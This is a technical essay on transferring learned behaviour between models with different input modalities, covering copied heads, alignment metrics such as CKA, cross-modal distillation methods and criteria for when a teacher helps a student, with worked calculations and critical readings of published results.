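# Transferring Learned Behaviour Between Models That Take Different Inputs

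## What is transferred, and what the two models must share

Cross-modal transfer moves learned behaviour from a model that takes one kind of input to a model that takes another, for instance from a text classifier to an image classifier. The two models cannot share training examples, because a network built for pixels cannot accept a sentence. The transfer therefore has to use either the vectors the models compute internally or the weights that compute those vectors.

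Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, trained a classifier on captions and then used it to label photographs. They took about 118,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with captions and object labels, and converted each into a vector of 512 numbers using the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks trained to produce similar vectors for an image and its caption. They trained a linear classifier on these vectors to predict which of 80 kinds of object the captioned photograph contained. Then, without retraining, they gave the classifier the vectors that CLIP's image half computes from photographs. Its micro-F1 (a score that penalises both missed objects and objects wrongly reported as present, with 1 as perfect) was 0.698 on held-out captions and 0.532 on photographs. A classifier with random weights scored about 0.07.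 A small nonlinear network's score fell less than the linear classifier's, from 0.712 to 0.636.

The classifier kept most of what it had learned when the input changed, but lost a fair amount. Zhang and colleagues also report that the linear classifier's predictions for a caption and its photograph agreed 95% of the time. I would put less weight on that number, because the random classifier's predictions also agree 86% of the time.

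### Terms

A *modality* is a kind of input, such as text, images, sound or depth maps. A model's *input space* is the set of inputs it can accept. CLIP's text half accepts token sequences, and its image half accepts 224-by-224 pixel images. An *encoder* turns an input into a vector, called the input's *embedding*. A *head* turns the embedding into a decision, text or an action. The *teacher* is the model whose behaviour someone wants to copy to another model, the *student*. In the COCO experiment, the teacher is the text encoder with the classifier, and the student is the image encoder with the same classifier.

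*Paired data* are examples recorded in two modalities at once, such as an image with its caption. *Distillation* means training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs or internal features. Ordinary distillation gives both models the same input, while cross-modal distillation gives each model a different modality of the same instance (Xie, Xu and Sanguinetti, 2025, *Information-Theoretic Criteria for Knowledge Distillation in Multimodal Learning*). Zhang and colleagues did not use distillation. They copied the head to the student, and their method relied on paired data only because CLIP had already been trained on it.

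"Behaviour" here can mean a decision rule, like the object classifier, a trait of generated output, such as a language model's habit of steering every answer towards one topic, or a policy, which is a rule that turns observations into actions, as in a robot. The formulas below apply to all three, but when a model produces text or actions step by step, they cover only one step, because a small change in one output alters the inputs to the next.

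### Three meanings of "sharing a space"

People say that two models "share a space" when they mean quite different things.

They may mean that the models accept the same inputs. Two image classifiers from different laboratories can take the same photograph, which is enough to compare their outputs or to distil one into the other, but their embeddings may be unrelated.

They may mean a *shared embedding space*. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) defines this formally. One encoder maps images into a space E, another maps captions into the same E, and similar objects have close embeddings there. Two encoders that both output 512 numbers do not share an embedding space unless they also place similar objects close together.

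They may also mean the same weights, as when one network processes both kinds of input, or when teacher and student are copies of one base model. Of these arrangements, the last matters for subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that does not express it.

A result about one of these does not carry over to the others. CLIP's two encoders have different inputs and different weights, yet a head trained on one still works on the other. Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, tested the opposite case, where inputs and weights are both shared. They rendered class names such as "horse" as pictures of text, so that the word and the photograph went into the same encoder as pixels. At each layer they trained a classifier on embeddings of photographs and tested it on embeddings of the rendered words, then did the reverse and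 averaged the two results.

In two encoders of about a billion parameters that had learned from images without captions (a DINO model and a masked autoencoder, MAE), this transfer between photographs and rendered words stayed near the chance baseline at every depth. Classifiers trained and tested on photographs did well, as did those trained and tested on rendered words, but the embedding of the rendered word "horse" did not align with that of a photograph of a horse. A single network with a single input space can therefore keep two modalities almost completely separate. In a CLIP image encoder of similar size, which was trained with captions, the embeddings did align, but only in roughly the last tenth of the network. Karki and colleagues also found measurable transfer in a DINO model with seven billion parameters and more training data, so transfer does not require caption training.

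### A guarantee for copied heads

Write the teacher as h(f_T(x_T)) and the student as h(f_S(x_S)). Here x_T and x_S are the two halves of a pair, f_T and f_S are the encoders, and h is the head they have in common. Two assumptions are needed:

- The paired embeddings are close: ‖f_T(x_T) − f_S(x_S)‖ ≤ e.
- The head is *L-Lipschitz*, meaning that its output changes by at most L times the distance between two embeddings: ‖h(u) − h(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖ for all u and v.

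Put the two embeddings in place of u and v and the result follows at once:

‖h(f_T(x_T)) − h(f_S(x_S))‖ ≤ L‖f_T(x_T) − f_S(x_S)‖ ≤ L·e.

For a linear head, L is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector (its spectral norm). *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models* (2023) shows that for several layers, L can be set to the product of the layers' norms, provided the activation functions between them do not amplify differences.

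Suppose the head computes one score, w·z + b, where w has length 2, so L = 2. Suppose also that paired embeddings are at most 0.1 apart, which for vectors of length 1 means a cosine similarity of at least 0.995. Then the two scores differ by at most 0.2, so a decision is guaranteed to carry over only if the teacher's score is more than 0.2 from the threshold. If the threshold is 0 and the teacher gives a caption a score of 0.5, the student's score for the photograph lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the decision carries over. If the teacher's score is 0.15, the student's could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.35, and the decision might flip.

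A small L·e is enough for transfer but isn't necessary, and real encoders can have a large mismatch. Zhang and colleagues found an average distance of 1.18 between CLIP's embeddings of a COCO photograph and its caption, in a space where no two embeddings can be more than 2 apart. With L = 2 the bound is 2.36, which rules out very little for a typical pair. Yet the classifier mostly worked. For a linear head the exact difference in score is w·(f_T(x_T) − f_S(x_S)), so only the part of the mismatch that lies along w affects the score, and much of CLIP's mismatch is an offset common to all pairs that a head can learn to ignore.

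Such bounds are also loose when the two models take identical inputs. In *PRISM*, Lin and Sun (2026) derived one for the difference in loss between a language model and a modified copy of it. Their bound includes an extra term for differences between the heads, which is also needed for any student with its own head. For a heavily compressed copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the exam benchmark MMLU, the bound was 267.7 and the measured difference was 0.37. Lin and Sun point out that the Lipschitz step applies the worst-case rate to every token, and that increases and decreases in loss partly cancel in the average. The bound still ranked the compressed models well by how much they had degraded, with a mean rank correlation of 0.875 across two model families and five benchmarks. I would use such bounds only to rank candidates, and measure the student's actual outputs for anything else.

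### Where the guarantee stops

The number e applies only to the kinds of pairs that were checked. If they were all street scenes, e does not cover X-rays, and if a behaviour appears only on unusual inputs, the pairs may not include any of those inputs. An average distance is weaker still, because it limits only the average change in output, and a few pairs can be far apart even when the average is small. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their own method, in which the encoders may poorly embed inputs far from CLIP's training data.

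The other limit is missing information, which better training cannot fix. Suppose two situations produce the same input for the student, but the teacher's outputs for them differ by D. The student has to give one output for both, so its output differs from the teacher's by at least D/2 in one of them. So e is at least D/(2L) on those pairs, whatever the encoder. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) note in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. A student with only touch sensors will not learn to sort by colour from a teacher with a camera, unless colour happens to correlate with shape.

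Captions and photographs each leave out information that the other contains. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) reports two COCO photographs with a cosine similarity of 0.96 under an image encoder, whose captions had a similarity of only 0.44 under a text encoder. One caption is about red double-decker buses and the other about an old building with a spire. The paper also reports two pictures of small birds on branches whose captions had a similarity of 0.97 and whose images had a similarity of −0.06. A caption can leave out a lot, depending on the task. In *TextTeacher* (2026), a linear classifier using only embeddings of machine-written captions classified images with just 52 to 53% accuracy.

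Inputs with similar but not identical embeddings cause a milder form of the same problem. *CANDOR* (Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn, 2026) uses the Lipschitz inequality to limit how far a head can separate them. If two unit-length embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.95, an L-Lipschitz head can put them on opposite sides of its threshold by a margin of at most 0.16·L. A larger L allows a wider margin but also weakens the guarantee L·e.

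### Similarity scores, and a case where they mislead

When encoders are trained separately, e is often undefined because their embeddings may differ in length. Researchers then usually report a score for how similar the two sets of embeddings are. Two such scores recur in this literature. Across modalities, both need paired data because they compare item i in one model with item i in the other.

*Linear CKA* (centred kernel alignment) comes from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Let X hold the teacher's embeddings, one row per item, and Y the student's embeddings of the paired items, after subtracting each column's mean. Then

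CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating either set of embeddings, or multiplying all of it by one constant, leaves the score unchanged.

*Mutual nearest-neighbour alignment*, in the form that Huh and colleagues use, starts from the k closest neighbours of each item. Let S_T(i) be the set of neighbours of item i in the teacher's embeddings and S_S(i) the set in the student's. The score for item i is

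m(i) = |S_T(i) ∩ S_S(i)| / k,

and the overall score is the average over items. It depends on k and on the size of the pool. With k = 10 and 1,024 items, unrelated embeddings would score about 0.01 by chance, and as *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes, the score goes to 1 for any two models as k approaches the whole pool. It also ignores distances: *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) stresses that it checks which items are neighbours and leaves open how far away they are.

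Neither score is enough to tell whether a copied head will work. Suppose two dogs and two cats have two-dimensional embeddings. The head outputs the first coordinate, and a positive value means "dog". The student's embeddings are the teacher's rotated by 90 degrees.

| Item | Teacher embedding | Teacher's output | Student embedding | Copied head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | (2, 1) | 2, dog | (−1, 2) | −1, cat |
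| Dog 2 | (2, −1) | 2, dog | (1, 2) | 1, dog |
| Cat 1 | (−2, 1) | −2, cat | (−1, −2) | −1, cat |
| Cat 2 | (−2, −1) | −2, cat | (1, −2) | 1, dog |

The columns already have mean zero. The entries of YᵀX are 0, −4, 16 and 0, so ‖YᵀX‖² = 272. XᵀX and YᵀY are both diagonal, with entries 16 and 4 in opposite orders, so each has norm √272. CKA is therefore 272/272 = 1. The nearest-neighbour score is also 1 for every k, because a rotation preserves all distances. Yet the copied head gets only two of four right, which is chance level. With a 180-degree rotation, it would have got all four wrong, and both scores would still have been 1. The Lipschitz bound does reflect the problem, because L is 1 and the points in every pair are √10, or about 3.2, apart.

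Rotating the student's embeddings back by 90 degrees before applying the head fully fixes the mismatch. The shape of the point cloud is not enough to find that rotation, because these four points form a rectangle, which looks the same after half a turn. Telling the dog end from the cat end requires at least one known pair. Something similar happens with full-sized models. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) compares separately trained image-text models before and after fitting a single rotation-like map between them.

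The scores can also be low when the copied head works. If we leave the student unrotated and multiply only its second coordinate by 10, Dog 1 sits at (2, 10) and Cat 1 at (−2, 10). CKA drops to 0.28, and the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 drops to 0 because each dog's closest neighbour is now a cat. The copied head still labels all four correctly because it uses only the first coordinate.

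## Training a student on paired inputs

Cross-modal distillation trains the student's own encoder and head, so the student's embeddings don't have to be aligned with the teacher's beforehand, as they do when the teacher's head is copied. It needs paired data, often thousands of examples. After training, the student runs without the teacher, which suits a device with only one kind of sensor, such as a smart speaker without a camera.

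### One training step

Take a video clip labelled "female singing", a teacher that sees the frames and a student that hears the soundtrack. The frames go to the teacher, whose weights are frozen, and the soundtrack goes to the student. Each network computes one raw score a_i per class, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(a_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(a_j/τ).

The *temperature* τ controls how evenly probability is spread across the classes. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at τ = 1, but 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at τ = 2. The softer probabilities show more clearly which wrong classes the teacher scores closest to the right one.

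The loss for the pair is

L = H(y, p_S) + λ · KL(p_T^τ ‖ p_S^τ).

H is the cross-entropy with the true label y, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct class at τ = 1. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_i p_i log(p_i/q_i), which is zero when the two distributions are equal. The weight λ sets how much the teacher counts relative to the label. *C2KD* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses this weighted sum, and *MST-Distill* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds the temperature. The optimiser then updates only the student's weights.

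Suppose the teacher's scores for female, male and child singing are 4, 2 and 0, and the student's are 2, 0 and 1. The cross-entropy is 0.41 and the divergence at τ = 2 is 0.14, so with λ = 1 the loss is 0.55. Both networks already give the highest score to the correct class, female singing, but the divergence term still pushes the student to score male singing above child singing, as the teacher does.

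Without labels, the first term disappears and the teacher supplies all the supervision, which is how the method was first used. *From Images to Words* (Sengupta, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Gupta, Hoffman and Malik (2016) trained a network on labelled colour images and used its mid-level representations to supervise a network for paired, unlabelled depth images. Also in 2016, Aytar, Vondrick and Torralba applied the idea to unlabelled video in SoundNet. Image networks classified the frames, and a sound network learned to predict those classifications from the soundtrack.

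The loss also works for models that generate text. If the teacher is a language model that takes a transcript as input and the student takes the recording, the divergence measures the difference between their next-token probabilities at each step of the answer. The two inputs are unusually closely paired because they contain the same words, but the student cannot learn how to respond to tone of voice from a teacher that receives only the transcript.

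### Matching something other than the outputs

Other terms can replace the divergence term. Below, z_T and z_S are the teacher's and student's embeddings of one pair, and Z_T and Z_S are those of a whole batch. The adapter g is a small trained network, and s_ij is the cosine similarity between the student's embedding of item i and the teacher's embedding of item j.

| What the student matches | Term added to the loss | What the models need in common |
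|---|---|---|
| Outputs | KL(p_T^τ ‖ p_S^τ) | The same classes or vocabulary |
| Features | ‖g(z_S) − z_T‖² | Equal embedding lengths after the adapter |
| Pairwise similarities | 1 − CKA(Z_T, Z_S) | Only the pairs |
| Contrastive pairs | −log[exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ)] | Equal embedding lengths after the adapter |

If feature matching succeeds, the teacher's head works on the student's adapted embeddings. A student trained for high CKA needs its own head, because CKA ignores rotations of the embedding space.

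Feature matching is the strictest of these, which is a drawback when the modalities differ widely. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Distillation For Widely Differing Modalities*, use a face-recognition teacher for a student that recognises speakers by voice. They find that forcing the student's features to equal the teacher's leads to overfitting, because the student is also trained to copy details that only a face has. They instead add a margin to the loss, so that the features need not match exactly, and share a classifier between the two modalities.

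Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Cross-Modal Knowledge via Feature Disentanglement*, locate the shared information more specifically, concluding that low frequencies carry the meaning common to both modalities. They apply a Fourier transform along the feature vector and split the result into a low-frequency half and a high-frequency half. For CREMA-D, a dataset of acted emotional speech with video, the cosine similarity between audio and visual features is 0.84 before the split, 0.91 in the low-frequency half and −0.02 in the high-frequency half. For AVE, a dataset of 4,143 clips showing 28 kinds of event, the figures are 0.74, 0.85 and −0.01.

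The similarities could also come from a constant positive offset shared by two feature vectors that are otherwise unrelated. If the offset makes up 0.84 of the squared length, the cosine similarity is 0.84. A filter that keeps the lower half of the frequencies keeps the whole offset but only half of the rest, so the similarity rises to 0.84/(0.84 + 0.08) = 0.91. The same calculation for AVE gives 0.74/(0.74 + 0.13) = 0.85. Both results match the reported values, and the high half, which has no offset, scores about zero, as expected. The similarities are therefore no evidence of shared meaning. The method may still be useful, since it subtracts the offset before comparing features and beat the undistilled student on all eight classification tests, by up to nine points (AVE vision, from 38.8% to 47.8%).

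No variant in the table is reliably best. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, a contrastive method with a voice teacher raised accuracy at recognising facial emotions from 74.7% to 77.4%. On VGGSound, a large collection of everyday video clips, the contrastive method lowered visual accuracy from 40.8% to 35.4%. Huo (2025) reports fuller results in *Towards Robust Multimodal Learning in the Open World*. There, a method that matches distances and angles between samples cut audio accuracy on VGGSound from 59.4% to 41.5%, the worst result of any method, although Li and colleagues think that relations between samples survive a change of modality better than features do.

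### Why audio and vision teach each other badly

Huo and colleagues tested ordinary distillation in both directions between sound and image. They trained one ResNet-18, a small standard convolutional network, per modality on AVE and on 50 VGGSound classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with their own method, C2KD, in the last column.

| Student | No distillation | Ordinary distillation | C2KD |
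|---|---|---|---|
| AVE, vision | 31.6 | 32.3 | 34.7 |
| AVE, audio | 52.8 | 46.6 | 54.9 |
| VGGSound, vision | 38.7 | 38.5 | 40.9 |
| VGGSound, audio | 59.4 | 56.3 | 61.9 |

An audio student would have done better trained alone than with a visual teacher. The same was true on AVE for all seven existing distillation methods compared, although the best lost only 0.6 points.

An obvious cause is that the visual teacher is weak. On AVE, the visual network gives the correct class an average probability of only 0.36, compared with 0.90 for the audio network, so imitating it pulls the audio student away from answers it had right. But this does not explain why the visual student gains so little from the much stronger audio teacher. Huo and colleagues point to how the two networks rank the wrong classes. A child singing sounds more like a woman singing but looks more like a man singing. Each ranking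 is reasonable for its own modality, but distillation makes the student copy the teacher's ranking.

They measure the agreement with *Kendall's rank correlation*. Each pair of classes scores +1 if both networks rank the two in the same order and −1 if they do not, and the correlation is the average score. In the singing example, the networks agree on two of three pairs, so the correlation is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.33. On VGGSound, the average correlation between the audio and visual networks was 0.08. Between two networks of different sizes, it was 0.49 when both took audio and 0.37 when both took images.

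To separate the two causes, Huo and colleagues split the divergence into a part for the correct class and a part for the relative probabilities of the wrong classes. On AVE, the audio student scored 48.0% when they distilled only the first part and 50.1% when they distilled only the second. Both parts hurt the student, but the first, which reflects the weak teacher's low confidence, hurt it somewhat more.

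C2KD changes the procedure by skipping training pairs whose rank correlation is zero or below, transferring only the probabilities of the wrong classes, and training the teacher along with the student. It also gives each network an extra head, called a "proxy", and passes information between the modalities through these proxies. In Huo's breakdown for AVE audio, letting the teacher train raised the distilled student's accuracy from 46.6% to 47.9%. Adding only the filter then raised it to 52.5%, while adding only the restriction to wrong classes raised it to 52.9%. Using both gave 54.3%, and the proxies added another 0.6 points. The final accuracy is 2.1 points higher than without distillation, so most of the improvement only recovers accuracy that the original distillation had lost.

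Some of that gain is possible without a second modality. Huo also tested self-distillation, in which a network learns from softened labels made without any other model. The best such method reached 53.5% for AVE audio and 40.2% for VGGSound vision. The VGGSound result is a gain of 1.5 points, compared with 2.2 for C2KD.

Training the teacher also changes the behaviour the student copies. This is harmless when the goal is a more accurate audio classifier, and the visual teacher even improved from 31.6% to 34.6%. But it is a problem for anyone trying to reproduce a particular teacher's behaviour, because the target changes during training. Accuracy on true labels is also a poor measure of how closely a student copies its teacher, because the student can become more accurate by diverging from it.

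Later tests have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues ran C2KD with the same type of network, and it scored below the undistilled student on four of six audio-visual tests, including CREMA-D audio (57.5% against 62.4%). Their undistilled audio network scored 63.7% on AVE, well above the 54.9% that Huo and colleagues obtained with C2KD. The gap in scores between the two groups' training setups is thus several times larger than the effect either group was measuring, and a gain of two points in one setup may not carry over to another.

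### Choosing among several teachers

If one teacher suits some examples and misleads on others, the student might do better with different teachers for different examples. Li and colleagues built MST-Distill to do this. They first train a network for each modality, plus one that takes all modalities together, and encourage their predictions to agree. They then make several versions of each teacher by inserting small modules that mask parts of its internal features. These modules are trained to bring the teacher's outputs closer to the student's. Finally, a routing network uses the student's output on each example to pick one teacher version for the student to learn from.

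On RAVDESS, where the task is to recognise eight emotions from a face or a voice, the visual student's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 78.7%, whereas ordinary distillation from the voice teacher lowered it to 70.4%. On a 141-class version of VGGSound, the visual student rose from 40.8% to 46.0%. Mutual learning, an older and simpler method in which the networks teach one another throughout training, also reached 46.0% there.

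The benefit comes from having several teachers and adapting them to the student, while routing among them seems to contribute very little. Averaged over the face and voice students on RAVDESS, accuracy was 70.8% without distillation and 73.7% when the student learned from the average of the unadapted teachers. Routing among those same teachers also gave 73.7%. Joint training and masking raised accuracy to 75.0% without routing and 75.2% with it. On VGGSound, routing made no difference after those two stages.

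The method also did little when the two halves of a pair were only loosely related. On CrisisMMD, a set of disaster-related tweets with pictures, it raised text accuracy by 0.6 points and lowered image accuracy by 0.3. On AV-MNIST, which pairs handwritten digits with spoken ones, both gains were below half a point.

### Pairs that match only by condition

Sometimes an experiment allows only loose pairing. Measuring a cell's gene expression and photographing the same cell under a microscope is too expensive at scale. In *A Cross Modal Knowledge Distillation & Data Augmentation Recipe for Improving Transcriptomics*, Bendidi, El Mesbahi and colleagues (2025) therefore pair samples from different experiments that share a cell type and a treatment. Their training data cover 1,700 chemical treatments at three concentrations, with 130,000 gene-expression samples and 20,000 images of human blood-vessel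 cells. In each pass through the data, they pair every expression sample with a randomly chosen image from the same treatment. The teacher can then pass on the treatment's general effect on cells, but not effects specific to one dish.

Both encoders stay frozen. Only a three-layer adapter on the gene-expression side is trained, using the contrastive loss with the image embeddings as fixed targets. Freezing the image side suits a small dataset, because training an image adapter as well gave worse results.

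The test checks whether the adapted embeddings place genes with known biological relationships near each other. It uses three datasets from experiments that disabled genes, instead of adding chemicals as in the training data. HUVEC-KO uses the same cell type as the training data, LINCS measures expression with a different technique, and SC-RPE1 measures single retinal cells. The table gives the percentage of known relationships recovered.

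| Method | HUVEC-KO | LINCS | SC-RPE1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 10.4 | 10.8 | 10.0 |
| Gene expression alone | 16.5 | 12.2 | 25.3 |
| Ordinary distillation | 16.0 | 11.8 | 23.9 |
| Contrastive distillation | 19.7 | 12.7 | 32.7 |
| Contrastive, with augmentation | 23.1 | 19.6 | 39.8 |

Ordinary distillation again does worse than no distillation, while the contrastive version clearly helps on two datasets but barely helps on LINCS. The augmentation in the last row randomly varies how the training procedure corrects expression data for differences between laboratory batches. It accounts for nearly all of the improvement on LINCS and also raises ordinary distillation's score there to 15.7%, so the final scores are only partly due to the images. The adapted embeddings kept about as much information about the original gene expression as the unadapted ones, which suggests that the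 student did not come to match the teacher simply by losing information from its own modality.

### Vision models as teachers for language models

A language model can copy which inputs a vision encoder represents as similar, though it cannot copy the encoder's outputs because the encoder has no vocabulary. *Cross-Modal Alignment Regularization* (Gan, Zhao and Isola, 2025) adds a term to language-model training that rewards similarity to a vision model's representations. In pretraining, this improved accuracy by 1.0 point on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and by 1.5 points on COPA, a test of causal reasoning.

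The larger follow-up by Gan, Zhao and colleagues, in *Seeing Helps Reasoning in Language Models*, gives the full procedure. At each step the language model trains on ordinary text and also reads a batch of image captions, while a frozen vision model processes the corresponding images. The loss is

L = L_text + λ · (1 − S),

where L_text is the usual next-token loss and S is a similarity score between the two sets of representations, by default from the language model's penultimate layer. The group tried CKA, a contrastive score and a divergence between similarity distributions. After training, the vision model is no longer needed.

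With GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model trained from scratch, the CKA version raised average accuracy over six benchmarks by 1.2 points and accuracy on COPA by 4.3 points. Gan and colleagues then fine-tuned seven newer models of 3 billion parameters or more. CKA beat the baseline in 37 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark and fell below it in the other five. Many differences were a few tenths of a point. Among the larger differences, Mistral-7B rose from 30.0% to 31.5% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, while a distilled DeepSeek model fell from 55.2% to 54.3% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday plausibility.

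Such gains could come from extra training on captions or from any additional constraint on the representations. Gan and colleagues checked both possibilities by replacing the vision model with an untrained one, keeping everything else the same, and by trying standard regularisers that involve no images. Neither did as well as the trained vision model, so the images seem to contribute something, though it is less clear what. The examples that improved often involved space or physical objects, such as where to tie a string to pull a swing, but they do not claim that the models acquired visual reasoning. Larger vision models were not consistently better teachers.

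Sengupta and colleagues avoid the need for a paired dataset by generating the second half of each pair. A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion or Midjourney produces an image representation for each text, and a small alignment module connects that representation to the language model reading the same text. With Stable Diffusion as the teacher, a six-layer BERT, a small language model, improved by 3.4% on language-understanding tasks. LLaMA-7B, a far larger model, improved by only 0.5% on average on a different set of reasoning tasks. The generated image is based entirely on the text, so it adds no new information about the particular example. Any benefit has to come from what the image model learned about the world in its training.

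## When a teacher with other inputs helps the student

Ordinary cross-modal distillation hurts a student about as often as it helps. In *TALD*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained students in ten directions, such as video to sound or text to images, with five runs each. Ordinary distillation beat training on labels alone in 42% of the 50 runs. FitNets, an early method that matches features, did so in 10%.

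Several groups have proposed conditions for distinguishing useful teachers from harmful ones. The proposals differ mainly in whether they include everything the teacher and student have in common or only what is relevant to the task.

### Information that both modalities carry about the label

A teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to how much it will help the student. Xue, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Modality Focusing Hypothesis*, trained a network to recognise spoken digits in AV-MNIST. It reached 68.4% accuracy without distillation and 70.1% with an audio teacher that was 84.6% accurate. A teacher that took both sound and images was 91.6% accurate, but its student reached only 69.7%.

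Xue and colleagues explain this by looking at which features determine the label. Suppose a camera films a guitarist while a violinist plays out of frame. An audio teacher can use the violin, but a student that sees only the video has nothing to connect that answer to. The guitar is present in both modalities, so the student can learn from what the teacher does with it. If d_0 label-relevant features occur in both modalities, d_T only in the teacher's and d_S only in the student's, the shared proportion is

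γ = d_0 / (d_0 + d_T + d_S).

The *modality focusing hypothesis* is that distillation works better the more the teacher relies on shared label-relevant features, that is, the larger γ is.

Synthetic data show the effect clearly because the experimenter controls γ. With γ = 0.5, a student scored 67.6% when trained alone and 67.9% with a teacher that used all its features. That teacher was 89.6% accurate. A teacher restricted to the shared features was less accurate, at 73.4%, but its student reached 70.3%.

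For linear classifiers with two classes, Xue and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the student's outputs differ from the teacher's on the training data. The bound goes to zero as γ goes to 1. However, the proof assumes that the two modalities' patterns of similarity between examples converge as γ rises, which is much of what needs proving. A small bound also doesn't guarantee that the student becomes more accurate, because it only ensures that the student copies the teacher well.

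Nobody knows γ for real data, so Xue and colleagues estimated how much shared label-relevant information each of the teacher's feature channels carried, and switched some channels off. With a voice teacher and a face student on the emotion dataset RAVDESS, the student scored 77.2% after ordinary distillation. Removing the channels with the least shared information raised this to 78.3%, and removing those with the most lowered it to 42.7%. The large drop is weak evidence, because removing channels at random also lowered the score by 12 points, and a teacher without its best channels may simply be a bad classifier. The one-point gain is more informative, and gains on VGGSound were similar (0.6 to 1.3 points).

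Another of their tests compared two teachers with nearly equal accuracy. The task was to label every pixel of an indoor photograph, and accuracy was measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions. A teacher that used depth images scored 37.3% and raised its student's score from 46.4% to 46.9%. A second teacher, which had learned to process both depth images and colour photographs with the same weights, scored 37.5%, and its student reached 47.9%. This fits the hypothesis, but the second teacher had also trained on the student's own kind of input, and a student taught by an ordinary colour-photograph teacher did just as well (48.0%).

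In the 50-run comparison, a method that Xue and colleagues built on this idea beat label-only training 70% of the time, and TALD beat it 84% of the time, with an average gain of 1.4 points. TALD splits each network's class scores into a part meant to be useful across modalities and a part specific to one modality, and distils only the first. But it also mixes the teacher's scores with those of another network trained on the student's own modality, so some of the gain may come from self-distillation.

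### Comparing two amounts of information

Xie and colleagues propose a criterion that one can compute before distilling. It uses *mutual information*, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is zero when the two are independent, and the values here are in nats (one fair coin flip is 0.69 nats). With H_T and H_S for the teacher's and student's representations and Y for the label, their hypothesis is that distillation helps when

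I(H_T; H_S) > I(H_S; Y).

They prove a version of this for linear regression. The inputs x_T and x_S have p numbers each, y is a single number, and all of them are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. The teacher's output is t = w_T·x_T with fixed weights. The student fits its weights w to n examples by minimising

Σ(y − w·x_S)² + λ Σ(w·x_S − t)².

Let s be the best possible linear prediction of y from x_S. The theorem assumes that

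- n and p grow together, with n/p approaching a constant above 1,
- the teacher's output varies no more than the label does, Var(t) ≤ Var(y),
- it does not correlate negatively with the label, Cov(t, y) ≥ 0, and
- I(t; s) > I(s; y).

Then for small enough λ the student's expected error is lower than without the teacher.

For Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), so the last condition only compares correlations. It requires t to correlate more strongly with s than the label does, which makes t a less noisy training target. The proof also shows a result that the theorem does not state. For small λ, the teacher helps whenever Cov(t, r) < Var(r), where r = y − s is the part of the label that the student cannot predict.

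A teacher that always outputs zero meets this condition, although its output carries no information. It helps because the extra term shrinks the student's weights slightly, which reduces overfitting. A teacher that outputs the exact label gives Cov(t, r) = Var(r) and doesn't help, since the student already has the labels. In this model, the teacher therefore helps by reducing noise, which it can do even if it fails the information criterion. A review, *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), likewise describes the criterion as sufficient in the Gaussian model and the converse as supported only by experiments.

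In the most striking of those experiments, the teacher learned to classify MNIST, a set of plain handwritten digits, and the student had to classify the same digits blended faintly into patches of photographs. Xie and colleagues then blurred the teacher's inputs step by step. In the table, the gap is I(H_T; H_S) − I(H_S; Y), and the change is the student's accuracy with distillation at temperature 3 minus its accuracy without distillation, in percentage points.

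| Blur | Gap, digit at 20% strength | Change | Gap, digit at 18% strength | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | +3.2 | 0.13 | +1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | +3.0 | 0.03 | +0.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.02 | +1.6 | −0.02 | −0.4 |
| 2.5 | −0.003 | −17.6 | −0.32 | −21.2 |
| 3.5 | −0.16 | −46.2 | −0.49 | −50.1 |

The gap and the change have the same sign in every row. The largest gain at any temperature was 3.5 points, with sharp or nearly sharp inputs at temperature 4. At temperature 1, the gain with sharp inputs was only 0.1 points, which is within the error.

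The losses, though, track the blur rather than the gap. At a blur of 2.5, the student lost 18 points in one setting and 21 in the other, even though the gaps differ by a factor of 100. A simpler explanation is that a teacher trained on sharp digits misclassifies blurred ones, and the student learns its mistakes. The teacher's accuracy on the blurred digits might have predicted the collapse just as well.

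CMU-MOSEI contains about 23,000 video segments of people expressing opinions, and the task is to classify each segment as positive or negative. A text teacher with 71.9% accuracy raised a vision student's accuracy from 62.3% to 63.4% and an audio student's from 59.4% to 61.7%. The criterion is easily met here, since the text and vision representations share an estimated 1.35 nats and the vision representation has 0.08 nats about the label. But a two-way label contains at most 0.69 nats, so the 1.35 estimate would meet the criterion however much the student had learned about the label, and at least 0.66 nats of the shared information must be about something else.

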